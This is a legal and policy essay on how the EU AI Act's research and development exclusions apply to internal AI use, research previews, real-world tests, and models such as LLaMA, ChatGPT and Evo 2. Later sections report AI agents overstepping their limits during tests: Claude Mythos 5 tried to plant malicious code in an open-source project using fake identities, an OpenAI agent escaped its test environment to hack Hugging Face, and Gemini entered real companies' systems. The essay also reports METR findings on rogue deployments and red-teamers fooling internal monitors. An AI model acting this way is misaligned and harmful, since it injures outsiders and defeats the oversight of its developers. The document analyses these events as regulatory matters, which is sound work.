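AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, to propose programs, scores them with automatic tests, and develops the best ones further. According to Pistillo, DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made Google's data centres more efficient and improved the design of its chips and the training of its AI models, including the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve uses. It also found new mathematics, such as a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers in fewer steps.

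Science was clearly only one of AlphaEvolve's purposes, so it does not qualify for the scientific-use exclusion. The multiplication method shows that the same work can serve both science and AI development. Mathematicians had worked on that kind of problem for decades, and AI training consists largely of multiplying grids of numbers.

Losing the exclusion has little effect on Google, because finding better algorithms is not a high-risk use and Google already has a provider's duties for the Gemini models it sells in Europe. That would change if Google put a stronger, unreleased Gemini model into the agent and let engineers in Munich use it. On Pistillo's reading, Google would then have a provider's duties for that model before anyone outside the company had seen it.

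Anthropic's work on lattice cryptography is a purer example of science. Lattice cryptography protects messages with mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because they expect it to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers reporting results that an internal Claude model had found.

The scientific-use exclusion probably does not cover the model, even though cryptographers would call this work scientific research and Anthropic shared the results. If it is a general-purpose Claude model, as its name suggests, Anthropic did not develop it specifically for science, despite its success in mathematics.

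Anthropic might have a stronger argument if it relied on the system around the model. Suppose its researchers built a program for mathematical research, with a proof checker and a library of papers, and used it for nothing else. The system might then qualify on its own under Pistillo's reading of the "or" in Article 2(6), though another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view. Even if Pistillo is right, only the research program would be excluded, because it would make little sense if a company could take a general-purpose model out of the Act by putting it inside a program for scientists.

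The exclusion may not matter for the lattice work, because the Act may never have applied. Anthropic is an American company, and if only staff in the United States used the model, nobody put a system into service in the EU. The Act could still apply if the proofs count as output used in the EU, since European cryptographers have certainly read the papers. But that reading would also cover any AI system that an American mathematician used to find a published theorem. If the Act did apply, the practical consequences would be small, because proving theorems is not high-risk.

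A regulator can learn little about the danger from the purpose of this work. The main result is a faster quantum method for solving certain lattice problems. The AI Office would presumably want to know about a model that can make progress on the problems behind encryption. Its developers discovered this ability through honest scientific work on the model, which they had not released.

### Who checks internal use

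Most of the checking so far has been voluntary, whatever the Act requires. In spring 2026, METR assessed companies' internal agents as a group, whereas earlier assessments had mostly covered one model at the time of its release. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and the models have improved a good deal since.

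One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if the company had been able to read the researcher's notes, as it can read much of a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI allowed a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour. They could read the company's code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and find out whether an agent could in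 principle evade or disable the monitoring. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report for internal use.

The review covered the system as it stood on 21 July and did not assess improvements already under way. Collins (2026) reported in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* that OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. Voluntary reviews are usually limited in this way because the company decides what outsiders see and for how long, and outsiders have no power to return and check again.

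Longer access may become more common. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access much like an employee's. He wants American law to require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing, audits, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. METR also lists an independent assessment, from October 2026, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

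Anthropic has gone further by restricting internal use itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The rule depends on when a model begins to work on its successors, an event the AI Act never mentions. A company can date that event more easily than it can prove a scientific purpose, and a law could use it too.

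Fourteen days is short. It would take up a little under a quarter of METR's average of two months between internal use and release, and the model could do other work in the meantime. The period gives staff a chance to notice problems like those OpenAI found in July, if the problems appear quickly. Anthropic set the rule for itself and can change it, whereas California law already requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use.

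The EU does get some information about internal use through its Code of Practice. Companies that sign it must submit a report on each model with systemic risk that they bring to market. As Pistillo points out, the report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories have to test for it. The AI Office could learn a good deal from these commitments, but usually only when a company is about to bring a model to market.

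When the Act's duties begin matters more now that companies are holding models back. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The pause keeps those models away from people who might misuse them. If the Act's duties for a model begin only at release, the pause also gives the company more time to use the model itself before those duties apply.

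## Published weights and products called research previews

Developers often release AI models without a formal product launch. A company may send a model's weights to outside researchers, or open a website to the public and call it a "research preview". If such a release counts as placing the model on the market, the development exclusion ends and the company takes on a provider's duties. But the same rule could apply to a doctoral student who uploads a model with a conference paper.

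The best-known releases of this kind are Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both came out before the AI Act became law, so applying the Act to them is hypothetical.

### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) give nine examples of placing a model on the market. A company does so when it first offers the model in the EU through a software library, a programming interface, a cloud service or a public repository. It also does so by handing over a physical copy, copying the model onto a customer's own computers, or building it into a website chatbot or a mobile app. The ninth example is internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. Every example refers to the EU market, though Orrick points out that the draft did not do this consistently.

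None of the examples depends on the developer's reasons, the price or the licence. The repository example, read alone, would cover anyone who uploads a general-purpose model for Europeans to download, but the Commission also says that each case must be assessed under the Act's definitions, which require a commercial activity. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

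Most small models fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, because the guidelines generally treat a model as one only if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The draft set the threshold at 10^22. A smaller model can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the models would help researchers who lacked the computing power to train their own. The licence prohibited commercial use. Meta granted access case by case and accepted applications from universities, governments, civil society and industrial research laboratories. Guillaume Lample, one of the developers, nevertheless described the weights as "open and available" in a post that Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta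 LLMs* (2023) reproduced.

About a week later, somebody posted the weights on an internet forum, where anyone could download them. In July, Meta released Llama 2, which most businesses could use for free. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence.

Meta supplied LLaMA when it gave approved applicants a copy, much as a company supplies a model by copying it onto a customer's computers. Meta offered the model worldwide, so some copies almost certainly went to the EU. Wernick and Meding think the scientific-use exclusion protects direct supply to a research partner. But Meta later reported more than 100,000 requests for access, far too many for the applicants to be partners in any ordinary sense.

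Meta was less obviously acting commercially, since it charged nothing. But Wagner and Bass (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg responds to the ChatGPT A.I. race with a new offering* that Meta was trying to create a buzz for its own technology, and Meta said in its announcement that smaller models were easier to adapt for "specific potential product use cases". The licence limited what recipients could do with LLaMA, but it did not change why Meta released it. Meta had also offered researchers another language model, OPT, on similar terms in 2022. The Blue Guide's criteria include the supplier's intentions and the regularity of supply, so a regulator could reasonably call the release commercial.

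Even then, Meta would have had few obligations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the 65-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. That is enough to count as a general-purpose model but only about one-eighteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. Meta would have needed technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Act requires protection against theft only for models with systemic risk, so Meta would not have been required to prevent the leak. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, took about 4.2 × 10^22 operations, which would have met the draft's criterion for a general-purpose model but not the final one.

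The leak probably did not place LLaMA on the market, because Meta did not supply those copies and whoever posted them was unlikely to be running a business. But it made the non-commercial licence very difficult to enforce. If a licence were enough to keep a model outside the Act, the model would stay outside even after strangers began using it however they liked. The Commission now treats a serious security breach involving a model with systemic risk, including the theft of its weights, as an incident that the provider must report.

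### ChatGPT and the research previews that followed

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. It said it wanted to get feedback from users and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. A million people signed up within five days. Two months later OpenAI announced a paid version at $20 a month.

ChatGPT is an easier case than LLaMA. A chatbot on a public website is one of the Commission's own examples, and Europeans could use ChatGPT, though OpenAI withdrew it from Italy for about a month after the country's data protection authority ordered the company in March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI was already selling access to related models, so the free website was almost certainly part of its business. Calling the launch a test would not have brought it under the development exclusion, which does not cover testing in real-world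 conditions.

Companies have started charging for products they still call research previews. In January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that used a web browser for its user, as a research preview for American subscribers paying $200 a month. In February it released GPT-4.5, a language model, under the same label. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens. OpenAI again said it wanted to understand the model's strengths and limitations. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that works with the files on a user's computer, as a research preview for subscribers to its Max plan, which started at $100 a month.

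The companies learn from these releases, but studying how customers use a product in order to improve it is product-oriented research, which the Act exempts only until the product is supplied. The Act makes no exception for unfinished products. The label mainly serves to warn customers that the product is unfinished and may be withdrawn. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after launch.

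Where a company offers a product matters much more than whether it calls the product a preview. OpenAI first released Operator only in the United States, and it left out the EU when it extended access to most other countries in February 2025. During that time OpenAI had not placed Operator on the EU market, and calling it a finished product would not have changed that.

It also matters whether the preview contains a new model. GPT-4.5 was a new model, but Cowork ran on Claude models that Anthropic already sold. Anthropic was therefore already the provider of those models, and the "research preview" label applied only to the system built around them.

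*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) doubts that a public release serves only science. The paper discusses a draft of the Act, but the phrase "sole purpose" survived into the final text. One of its examples is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that grew partly out of research at a Munich university and that Stability AI released to the public in 2022. The doubt is well founded for a tool that anyone can use for any task, but less convincing for a narrow model that only specialists would want, even if anyone can download it.

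### The researcher who uploads a model

In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding argue that uploading the code, data and model from an ordinary machine-learning project may bring the work under the Act, because the scientific-use exclusion, as they read it, does not cover publication. In such a project, researchers download code, data and an existing model, adapt and test them, and write a paper. They then upload their own versions to a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, as NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, encourages them to do.

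Suppose a doctoral student trains a program to rank job applications to study how such programs discriminate. The student publishes the weights with a paper and adds a web page where readers can try the program. Nobody uses it for hiring. But ranking applicants is on the high-risk list, and the demo makes the model part of a system. If the upload counts as placing that system on the market, the student may have to meet all the high-risk duties, including maintaining the program for as long as it stays online.

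If company researchers publish an early version of a system with a paper, the legal duties could start to apply to the whole project, perhaps years before there is a product, even if the company intends to comply at launch. Wernick and Meding expect the uncertainty to discourage company researchers in particular from publishing.

Their argument that uploading may not be research relies partly on the Oxford dictionary, which defines research as systematic investigation that contributes to knowledge. They suggest that the investigation is complete before anyone uploads the model. This part of the argument is weak because other scientists often need the model to check the result. The European data protection authorities treat verifiable results as a sign of genuine research.

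Wernick and Meding also warn that even in-house research on a banned practice could lead to liability. They mention research on face recognition, including a study of whether a person's face reveals their political views. The warning seems too cautious, since both exclusions exempt qualifying work from the whole Act, including the bans.

The Act exempts AI systems released under open-source licences unless they are high-risk, so the exemption would not cover the student's demo. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, an open-source licence removes the documentation duty and the requirement that foreign providers appoint a representative in the EU. Providers must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary.

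### What Wernick and Meding propose

Wernick and Meding want the EU to amend the Act, or issue an authoritative interpretation, to confirm that researchers may publish their systems and models. Public research institutions would get the same concessions as small companies, since they also have few lawyers and administrators. Researchers could label their releases "pre-compliance research publications". The proposal would need a way to stop commercial developers from using the same route.

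In the meantime, they advise researchers to:

- publish models and not systems where possible;
- state that they are sharing the model only for scientific research;
- state that it is not for high-risk uses;
- restrict access and use to research;
- make anyone who downloads it accept that another use would significantly change its purpose and could make them the provider.

Publishing only the weights is good advice for the student because the high-risk rules apply to systems, but Wernick and Meding note that uploading a model to certain repositories could turn it into a system. The statements about purpose should help too, because whether a system is high-risk depends on the use its provider intends. These statements would not protect a company that called its recruitment software a research model while selling it to employers, or a researcher who ignored an obvious danger.

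For general-purpose models the advice works badly, as Wernick and Meding concede. Publishing the model is what starts the duties, so it does not help to leave out the interface. A research-only licence can even make things worse. The European Commission does not accept such a licence as open-source, and it counts free academic use combined with paid commercial use as making money from the model. A university that releases a large language model for research only therefore loses the open-source exemptions, without any certainty that the scientific-use exclusion applies. (Llama 2 would not qualify as open-source either, because the Commission also rejects licences that restrict use above a certain number of users.)

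Few academics are in this position. Reaching 10^23 operations would take a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips about 23 days at half their peak speed. Researchers more often fine-tune somebody else's model, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this does not automatically make them providers. Under the guidelines, they normally become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. In March 2023, a Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples to make a chatbot called Alpaca, using well under a thousandth of the computation needed to reach that threshold.

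### Can one rule separate the two?

The best available test is whether the activity is commercial. This covers ChatGPT, the paid previews and probably LLaMA, but on an ordinary reading it does not cover a student who uploads one model with a paper.

| Release | Terms | Supplied in the EU? | Commercial activity? | Solely scientific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Free to the public | Yes | Yes | No |
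| LLaMA, 2023 | Free for approved researchers | Almost certainly | Probably | Doubtful |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Free for most businesses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operator, 2025 | $200 a month | Not at first | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | Subscription or payment per token | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cowork, 2026 | From $100 a month | Yes | Yes | No |
| The student's ranking program | Free download and demo | Yes | Probably not, but Wernick and Meding read the term broadly | Yes, unless publication ends the exclusion |

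Wernick and Meding's broader reading of "commercial", which includes anything done in a professional context, could bring the student under the Act too. But public authorities would be covered without that reading. An authority puts a system into service when it builds the system for its own use or supplies it directly to another authority for first use, and the definition of putting into service does not require a commercial activity. Courts could therefore protect the student by reading "commercial" narrowly, and the Act would still apply to a city that wrote its own software to decide benefit claims.

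Models that company researchers publish with a paper would remain a difficult case. Almost everything a company does is related to its business in some sense, yet a small model that lets others check a finding about bias is no more a product than the student's model. A fair approach would be to ask whether the company released more than readers need to check the paper, and whether it sells the model or anything built on it. ChatGPT fails on both counts, because OpenAI sells access to it and released it with a blog post but no scientific paper of its own, and readers don't need a public chatbot to verify a result. LLaMA did come with a paper, and other researchers needed the weights to study it, so it might have qualified as research under this approach.

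A narrow reading of "commercial" would also let a wealthy charity train a model above the threshold for systemic risk, publish the weights for free and argue that it had never engaged in a commercial activity. Others could do the same harm with those weights whatever the charity's motives, and nobody could recall the copies. Lawmakers could close this gap by treating the publication of any model above the threshold as placing it on the market, whoever releases it. That would not affect the student, whose model took far fewer than 10^25 operations to train.

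## Tests in hospitals and on the open internet

A company can lose the development exclusion before it publishes or sells anything, because the last sentence of Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" inside the AI Act. A developer that tries an unfinished system on real patients or job applicants can therefore have legal duties. This rule works reasonably well for planned trials, such as those in hospitals, but much less well for AI agents that attack real organisations over the internet during what their developers think is a simulation, which happened several times in 2026.

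### The rules for real-world tests

Article 3(57) defines a real-world test as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The test does not count as putting the system into service if the developer follows Article 60 or works in a "regulatory sandbox", where public authorities supervise the trial. Meszaros and colleagues describe real-world testing as putting a system into service in a controlled environment. A developer that skips the controls loses the exemption, so the authorities could treat the test as the system's first use.

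Article 60 requires the developer to:

- submit a testing plan to the authority in the member state where the test will take place, and get its approval (silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law requires an explicit answer);
- register the test in an EU database;
- finish within six months, or twelve if it explains to the authority why it needs longer;
- have qualified people oversee the test;
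- make sure that people can reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.

If something goes seriously wrong, the developer must report it and either fix the problem at once or stop the test.

Article 61 also requires informed consent. Participants must be told beforehand what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The police may test without consent if asking for it would defeat the test, but then the test must not harm the people involved.

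In the 2024 text, Article 60 covered only high-risk systems on the Annex III list, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides which emergency patients to treat first. Most diagnostic software is instead high-risk as a medical device, and Article 60 left its testing to medical device law, which has separate rules on approval and consent. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have extended Article 60 to medical devices and several other kinds of product. A developer planning a hospital trial needs to check how much of that extension the adopted regulation kept.

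The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, to late 2027 and 2028 under the provisional deal described in ComplexDiscovery's *Ireland's AI regulator role gets a hard look at Dublin Tech Summit*. Article 60 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so the delay may not apply to its testing rules.

### A silent system in a hospital

Meszaros and colleagues imagine an AI system in a hospital room that records conversations, diagnoses and patient data and sends them to a laboratory, but shows the clinicians nothing. To set aside medical-device law as far as possible, suppose that the system is meant to rank emergency patients by urgency, a use listed in Annex III. For three months it ranks everyone who arrives. The nurses never see the rankings, and the developers later compare them with what happened to the patients.

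Meszaros and colleagues think that running an AI system silently on a ward may be real-world testing even if it affects nobody's treatment, because the definition depends on what the system is for. If its purpose is to support diagnosis or treatment, a silent run can test that purpose. They think the work could stay within the development exclusion, even on the same ward, if the developers only want to check the hardware, the data connection or how well the system copes with noise.

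The wording supports them. A silent trial produces the kind of data that Article 3(57) mentions, and the definition does not require anyone to act on the results. Developers often want to know how well a system would do its job before they let it do the job, and a test is a way of finding out. That is a reply to the possible objection that a triage system only serves its purpose when it helps somebody decide.

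The results are odd, though. Requiring reversibility is pointless when there is no decision to reverse, and consent is hard to get from emergency patients, some of whom are unconscious. The Act's definition of a test subject also requires that the person "participates" in the test, and it is unclear whether patients do when a hidden program only reads their records. The developers could instead store the same records and run the system on them in the laboratory the next morning, which looks like ordinary development with real data. Either way, the patients would be in much the same position and data protection law would apply.

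As Meszaros and colleagues point out, the Act does not define "real-world conditions" separately, so a court could limit the term to tests whose results reach someone. That would be sensible for the patients in this example, but regulators would not hear about a silent system until its developers were ready to display its results.

### Four ways around the testing rules

Meszaros and colleagues describe four hypothetical schemes for testing a system in the real world while calling it laboratory research. They expect such schemes to fail because they read Article 2 as covering any system that affects people in the EU, wherever its provider is. They also cite recital 22, which addresses foreign systems whose output reaches the EU.

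This conclusion seems hasty. Article 2 lists the people and companies that the Act covers, but a system does not fall under the Act just because it affects somebody in the EU. The development exclusion is in the same article, so the article's breadth can't show that the exclusion has ended. The four schemes also differ considerably.

In the first case, a Belgian company trains a model and hires an Indian company to test it on patients in India. Meszaros and colleagues worry that EU regulators would struggle to enforce the rules there. A more basic problem is that the rules may not apply. Article 60 requires the developer to send its plan to the authority in the member state where the test takes place, but here both the test and the patients are outside the EU. The Belgian company would have to follow Indian law, and would come under the Act's high-risk rules when it brought the system to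 Europe. By then it would also need data suited to the place where hospitals will use the system, so a test in India alone might not help it much.

The second scheme is a simulation that the developers quietly update with live data. Real data alone should not turn a simulation into a real-world test, because otherwise few laboratories could develop anything useful. A simulated emergency ward that receives yesterday's admission figures is still a simulation. But if the program receives each patient's details in real time and predicts what will happen to that patient, it is much closer to the silent triage system. The developers' claim that everything was under laboratory control would then be misleading.

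Splitting a system is the most obviously artificial scheme. A developer divides a diagnostic platform into three parts and gets approval to test only the part that prepares the images. It keeps the two diagnostic models in the laboratory and trains them on data from the test, but leaves them out of the test plan. A regulator should be able to defeat this scheme by asking what the parts are for. If the images go straight to the diagnostic models and the developer means to sell all three parts together, they form one system with one intended purpose. But the split is hard to notice, because the regulator sees only the plan that the developer submits.

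The fourth scheme is silent data capture, a version of the hospital case in which a device on the ward streams conversations between patients and doctors to the laboratory, where the system makes its predictions. Meszaros and colleagues object that the system still operates outside the laboratory. That depends on whether the device is part of the AI system. If it is little more than a microphone, the developer can fairly argue that only data collection happens in the hospital. Even then, the scheme would almost certainly break the GDPR by secretly recording medical conversations.

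### What Claude Mythos 5 did in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI turned off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do. It also let the models use the internet, partly so they could download tools.

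During a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AISI, some AI models used the open internet to act against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

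In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was careful. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

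The design of the test partly explains what happened. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look unsolvable to the agent unless it went beyond its limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, either. But AISI does not think the design is the full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. In a summary of the investigation, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment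 must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Would the EU rules have covered the test?

AISI is outside the EU, so Anthropic did not place Mythos 5 on the EU market by giving AISI access, though it may have done so in another way. AISI stresses that the models it tested were not commercially available in those configurations. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 to invited customers through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, without the safety classifiers that it builds into Fable 5, the sibling model on general sale. AISI may therefore have tested a version closer to the one those customers received than its statement suggests.

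An invitation-only programme can count as market placement. If Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 commercially to one bank in Frankfurt, that would probably be enough. If every participant was outside the EU, the programme would not count, unless Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are one model with different filters and Anthropic sold Fable 5 in Europe. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model with the EU after months of requests, but giving officials access for an inspection is hardly commercial supply. The Commission declined to say which model versions are available in the EU, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

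Even if Mythos 5 was on the market, AISI's exercise fits the definition of real-world testing poorly. Anthropic offered the model for defending computer systems, while AISI tested how well it could attack them. A good defender has to find the same flaws as an attacker, but AISI was measuring the potential for misuse, not testing the model for its intended purpose. AISI was also not checking whether the model complied with the AI Act. And the exercise was meant to take place on a simulated network, although the agents could leave it.

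Strangely, a hospital that carefully tests a triage program for its intended purpose needs a plan, approval and consent, but a hacking test that accidentally reaches the open internet doesn't count as real-world testing. If the model is still in development, the accident may then fall within the development exclusion.

Changing the definition alone would not help much, because Article 60 applies only to high-risk systems. Mythos 5 and its tools form a system, but hacking exercises are not on Annex III's list of high-risk uses. If AISI's exercise had been a real-world test on EU territory, the development exclusion would have ended, but Article 60 would still have required no plan or approval.

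The relevant duties are in Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk. Their providers must carry out evaluations that include adversarial testing, or trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, much as AISI did. They must also manage risks that stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. This is a better basis for regulating laboratory accidents than the rules on real-world testing, at least for a model that is already on the market. But Article 55 binds only the provider, so it would cover Anthropic's part in the exercise and not AISI's. Anthropic also might not have had to report the attack as a "serious incident", because the Act's definition requires some kind of serious harm, which the maintainer prevented.

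For tests of dangerous abilities, lawmakers could usefully borrow some of Article 60's requirements, such as a plan, qualified supervisors and a duty to stop when something goes wrong. Consent would not work, because nobody can ask every stranger whom an agent might contact, and the effects of a test might not be reversible once a software project has accepted bad code. Safety would therefore have to depend mainly on containment. After the incident, AISI decided to monitor tests as they run and to allow internet access only for a specific reason.

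### The Commission's response to the laboratory incidents

Press reports of the Commission's investigation cover Anthropic's own incidents and the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, but not AISI's exercise. Anthropic's models did not have to escape because they already had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner built the tests and left them connected by mistake, while the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, recounts a similar case that Google disclosed on 18 September. A Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies after finding information online and guessing login details that it believed were part of the test.

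| Incident | Who ran the test | How the model reached outsiders | In reports of the EU investigation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | It escaped the test environment | Yes |
| Claude models, four incidents | Anthropic, using a partner's tests | The partner's set-up had internet access by mistake | Yes, three organisations |
| Gemini, three companies | Google | It found information online and guessed login details | No |
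| Open-source project | AISI | AISI allowed internet access | No |

The Commission began with informal talks. On 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that officials were discussing the incidents with both companies. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that some providers had not received the Office's first formal requests because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

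The Commission's tone hardened at a press briefing on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier called on the companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the Commission's power to withdraw or recall models (KIberblick quotes the remarks). By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had also received formal requests, in what Euronews called the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells the Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry. Scannell said that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU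 market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

Scannell is right about putting into service, since nobody supplied the OpenAI agent to Hugging Face. The official's phrase about an effect on the EU market resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, but that definition describes what providers have to assess, not when the Act starts to apply. The comparison with a virus also supports the Commission's position less than it seems to, because biosafety rules apply to a laboratory before anything leaks, whereas on the official's account the Act would apply only after the escape.

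A better argument has since emerged in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, which cites a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This fits the word "development" in Article 55, and the Commission would not have to treat the escaped agent as if someone had released it. The risks are also of the right kind, since the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among those that providers of the most advanced models must address.

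The argument is strong if the model was already on sale in the EU. For an unreleased model, it depends on the older dispute over whether any duties apply before release. One of Anthropic's four incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so whether Anthropic had any duties for that version at the time depends on the same dispute.

A company's response to an incident should count too. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, then found a fourth after discovering that the search had missed some transcripts. It widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and reported no other cases that were as severe. That is a serious effort, but it also shows that Anthropic went months without knowing that its model had broken into somebody's computers. The independent experts who advise the AI Office told Virkkunen in October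 that many such incidents may go unreported (Bot Mutiny).

The companies might also have a defence based on timing. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their first incidents in July, and the AI Office's powers began on 2 August. The duties for new general-purpose models had applied for a year by then, but a company could argue that the Commission may not fine it for something that happened before the Commission had the power to fine. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same weaknesses continued after 2 August. This may be one reason its questions cover how the companies contain their models now, as well as what went wrong in the summer.

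On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. If the Commission fines either company, that company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which might have to interpret the development exclusion for the first time.

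## Two dangerous models, Evo 2 and Claude Mythos Preview

The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their models broke into other organisations' computers. Even without such an accident, a model can be dangerous because of what people could do with it. Evo 2, a model that writes DNA, is free for anyone to download, and its makers have almost no duties under the AI Act. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at hacking. Whether Anthropic had duties for the model depended mostly on where those organisations were, and hardly at all on how well it could hack.

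### What Evo 2 does

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built Evo 2 with the chip maker Nvidia and several universities, and released it in February 2025. Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. It can work with sequences of up to a million letters, according to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*. Scientists use it to estimate whether a mutation is probably harmful and to write new stretches of DNA. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* contrasts it with protein models, which cover only the 2% of human DNA that carries instructions for proteins. The other 98% includes the sequences that control when genes are active.

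Arc trained the largest version, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes. At the usual six operations per parameter per letter, that comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Meta used more than 15 times as much computation to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so the same article overstates Evo 2's scale in saying that it matches the leading text models.

The developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi out of the training data. When they asked the model for human viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. That is reassuring about use of the model as Arc released it, but anyone can download the weights and train them further. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined how well the safeguard survives extra training and concluded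 that filtering the data alone may not be enough protection.

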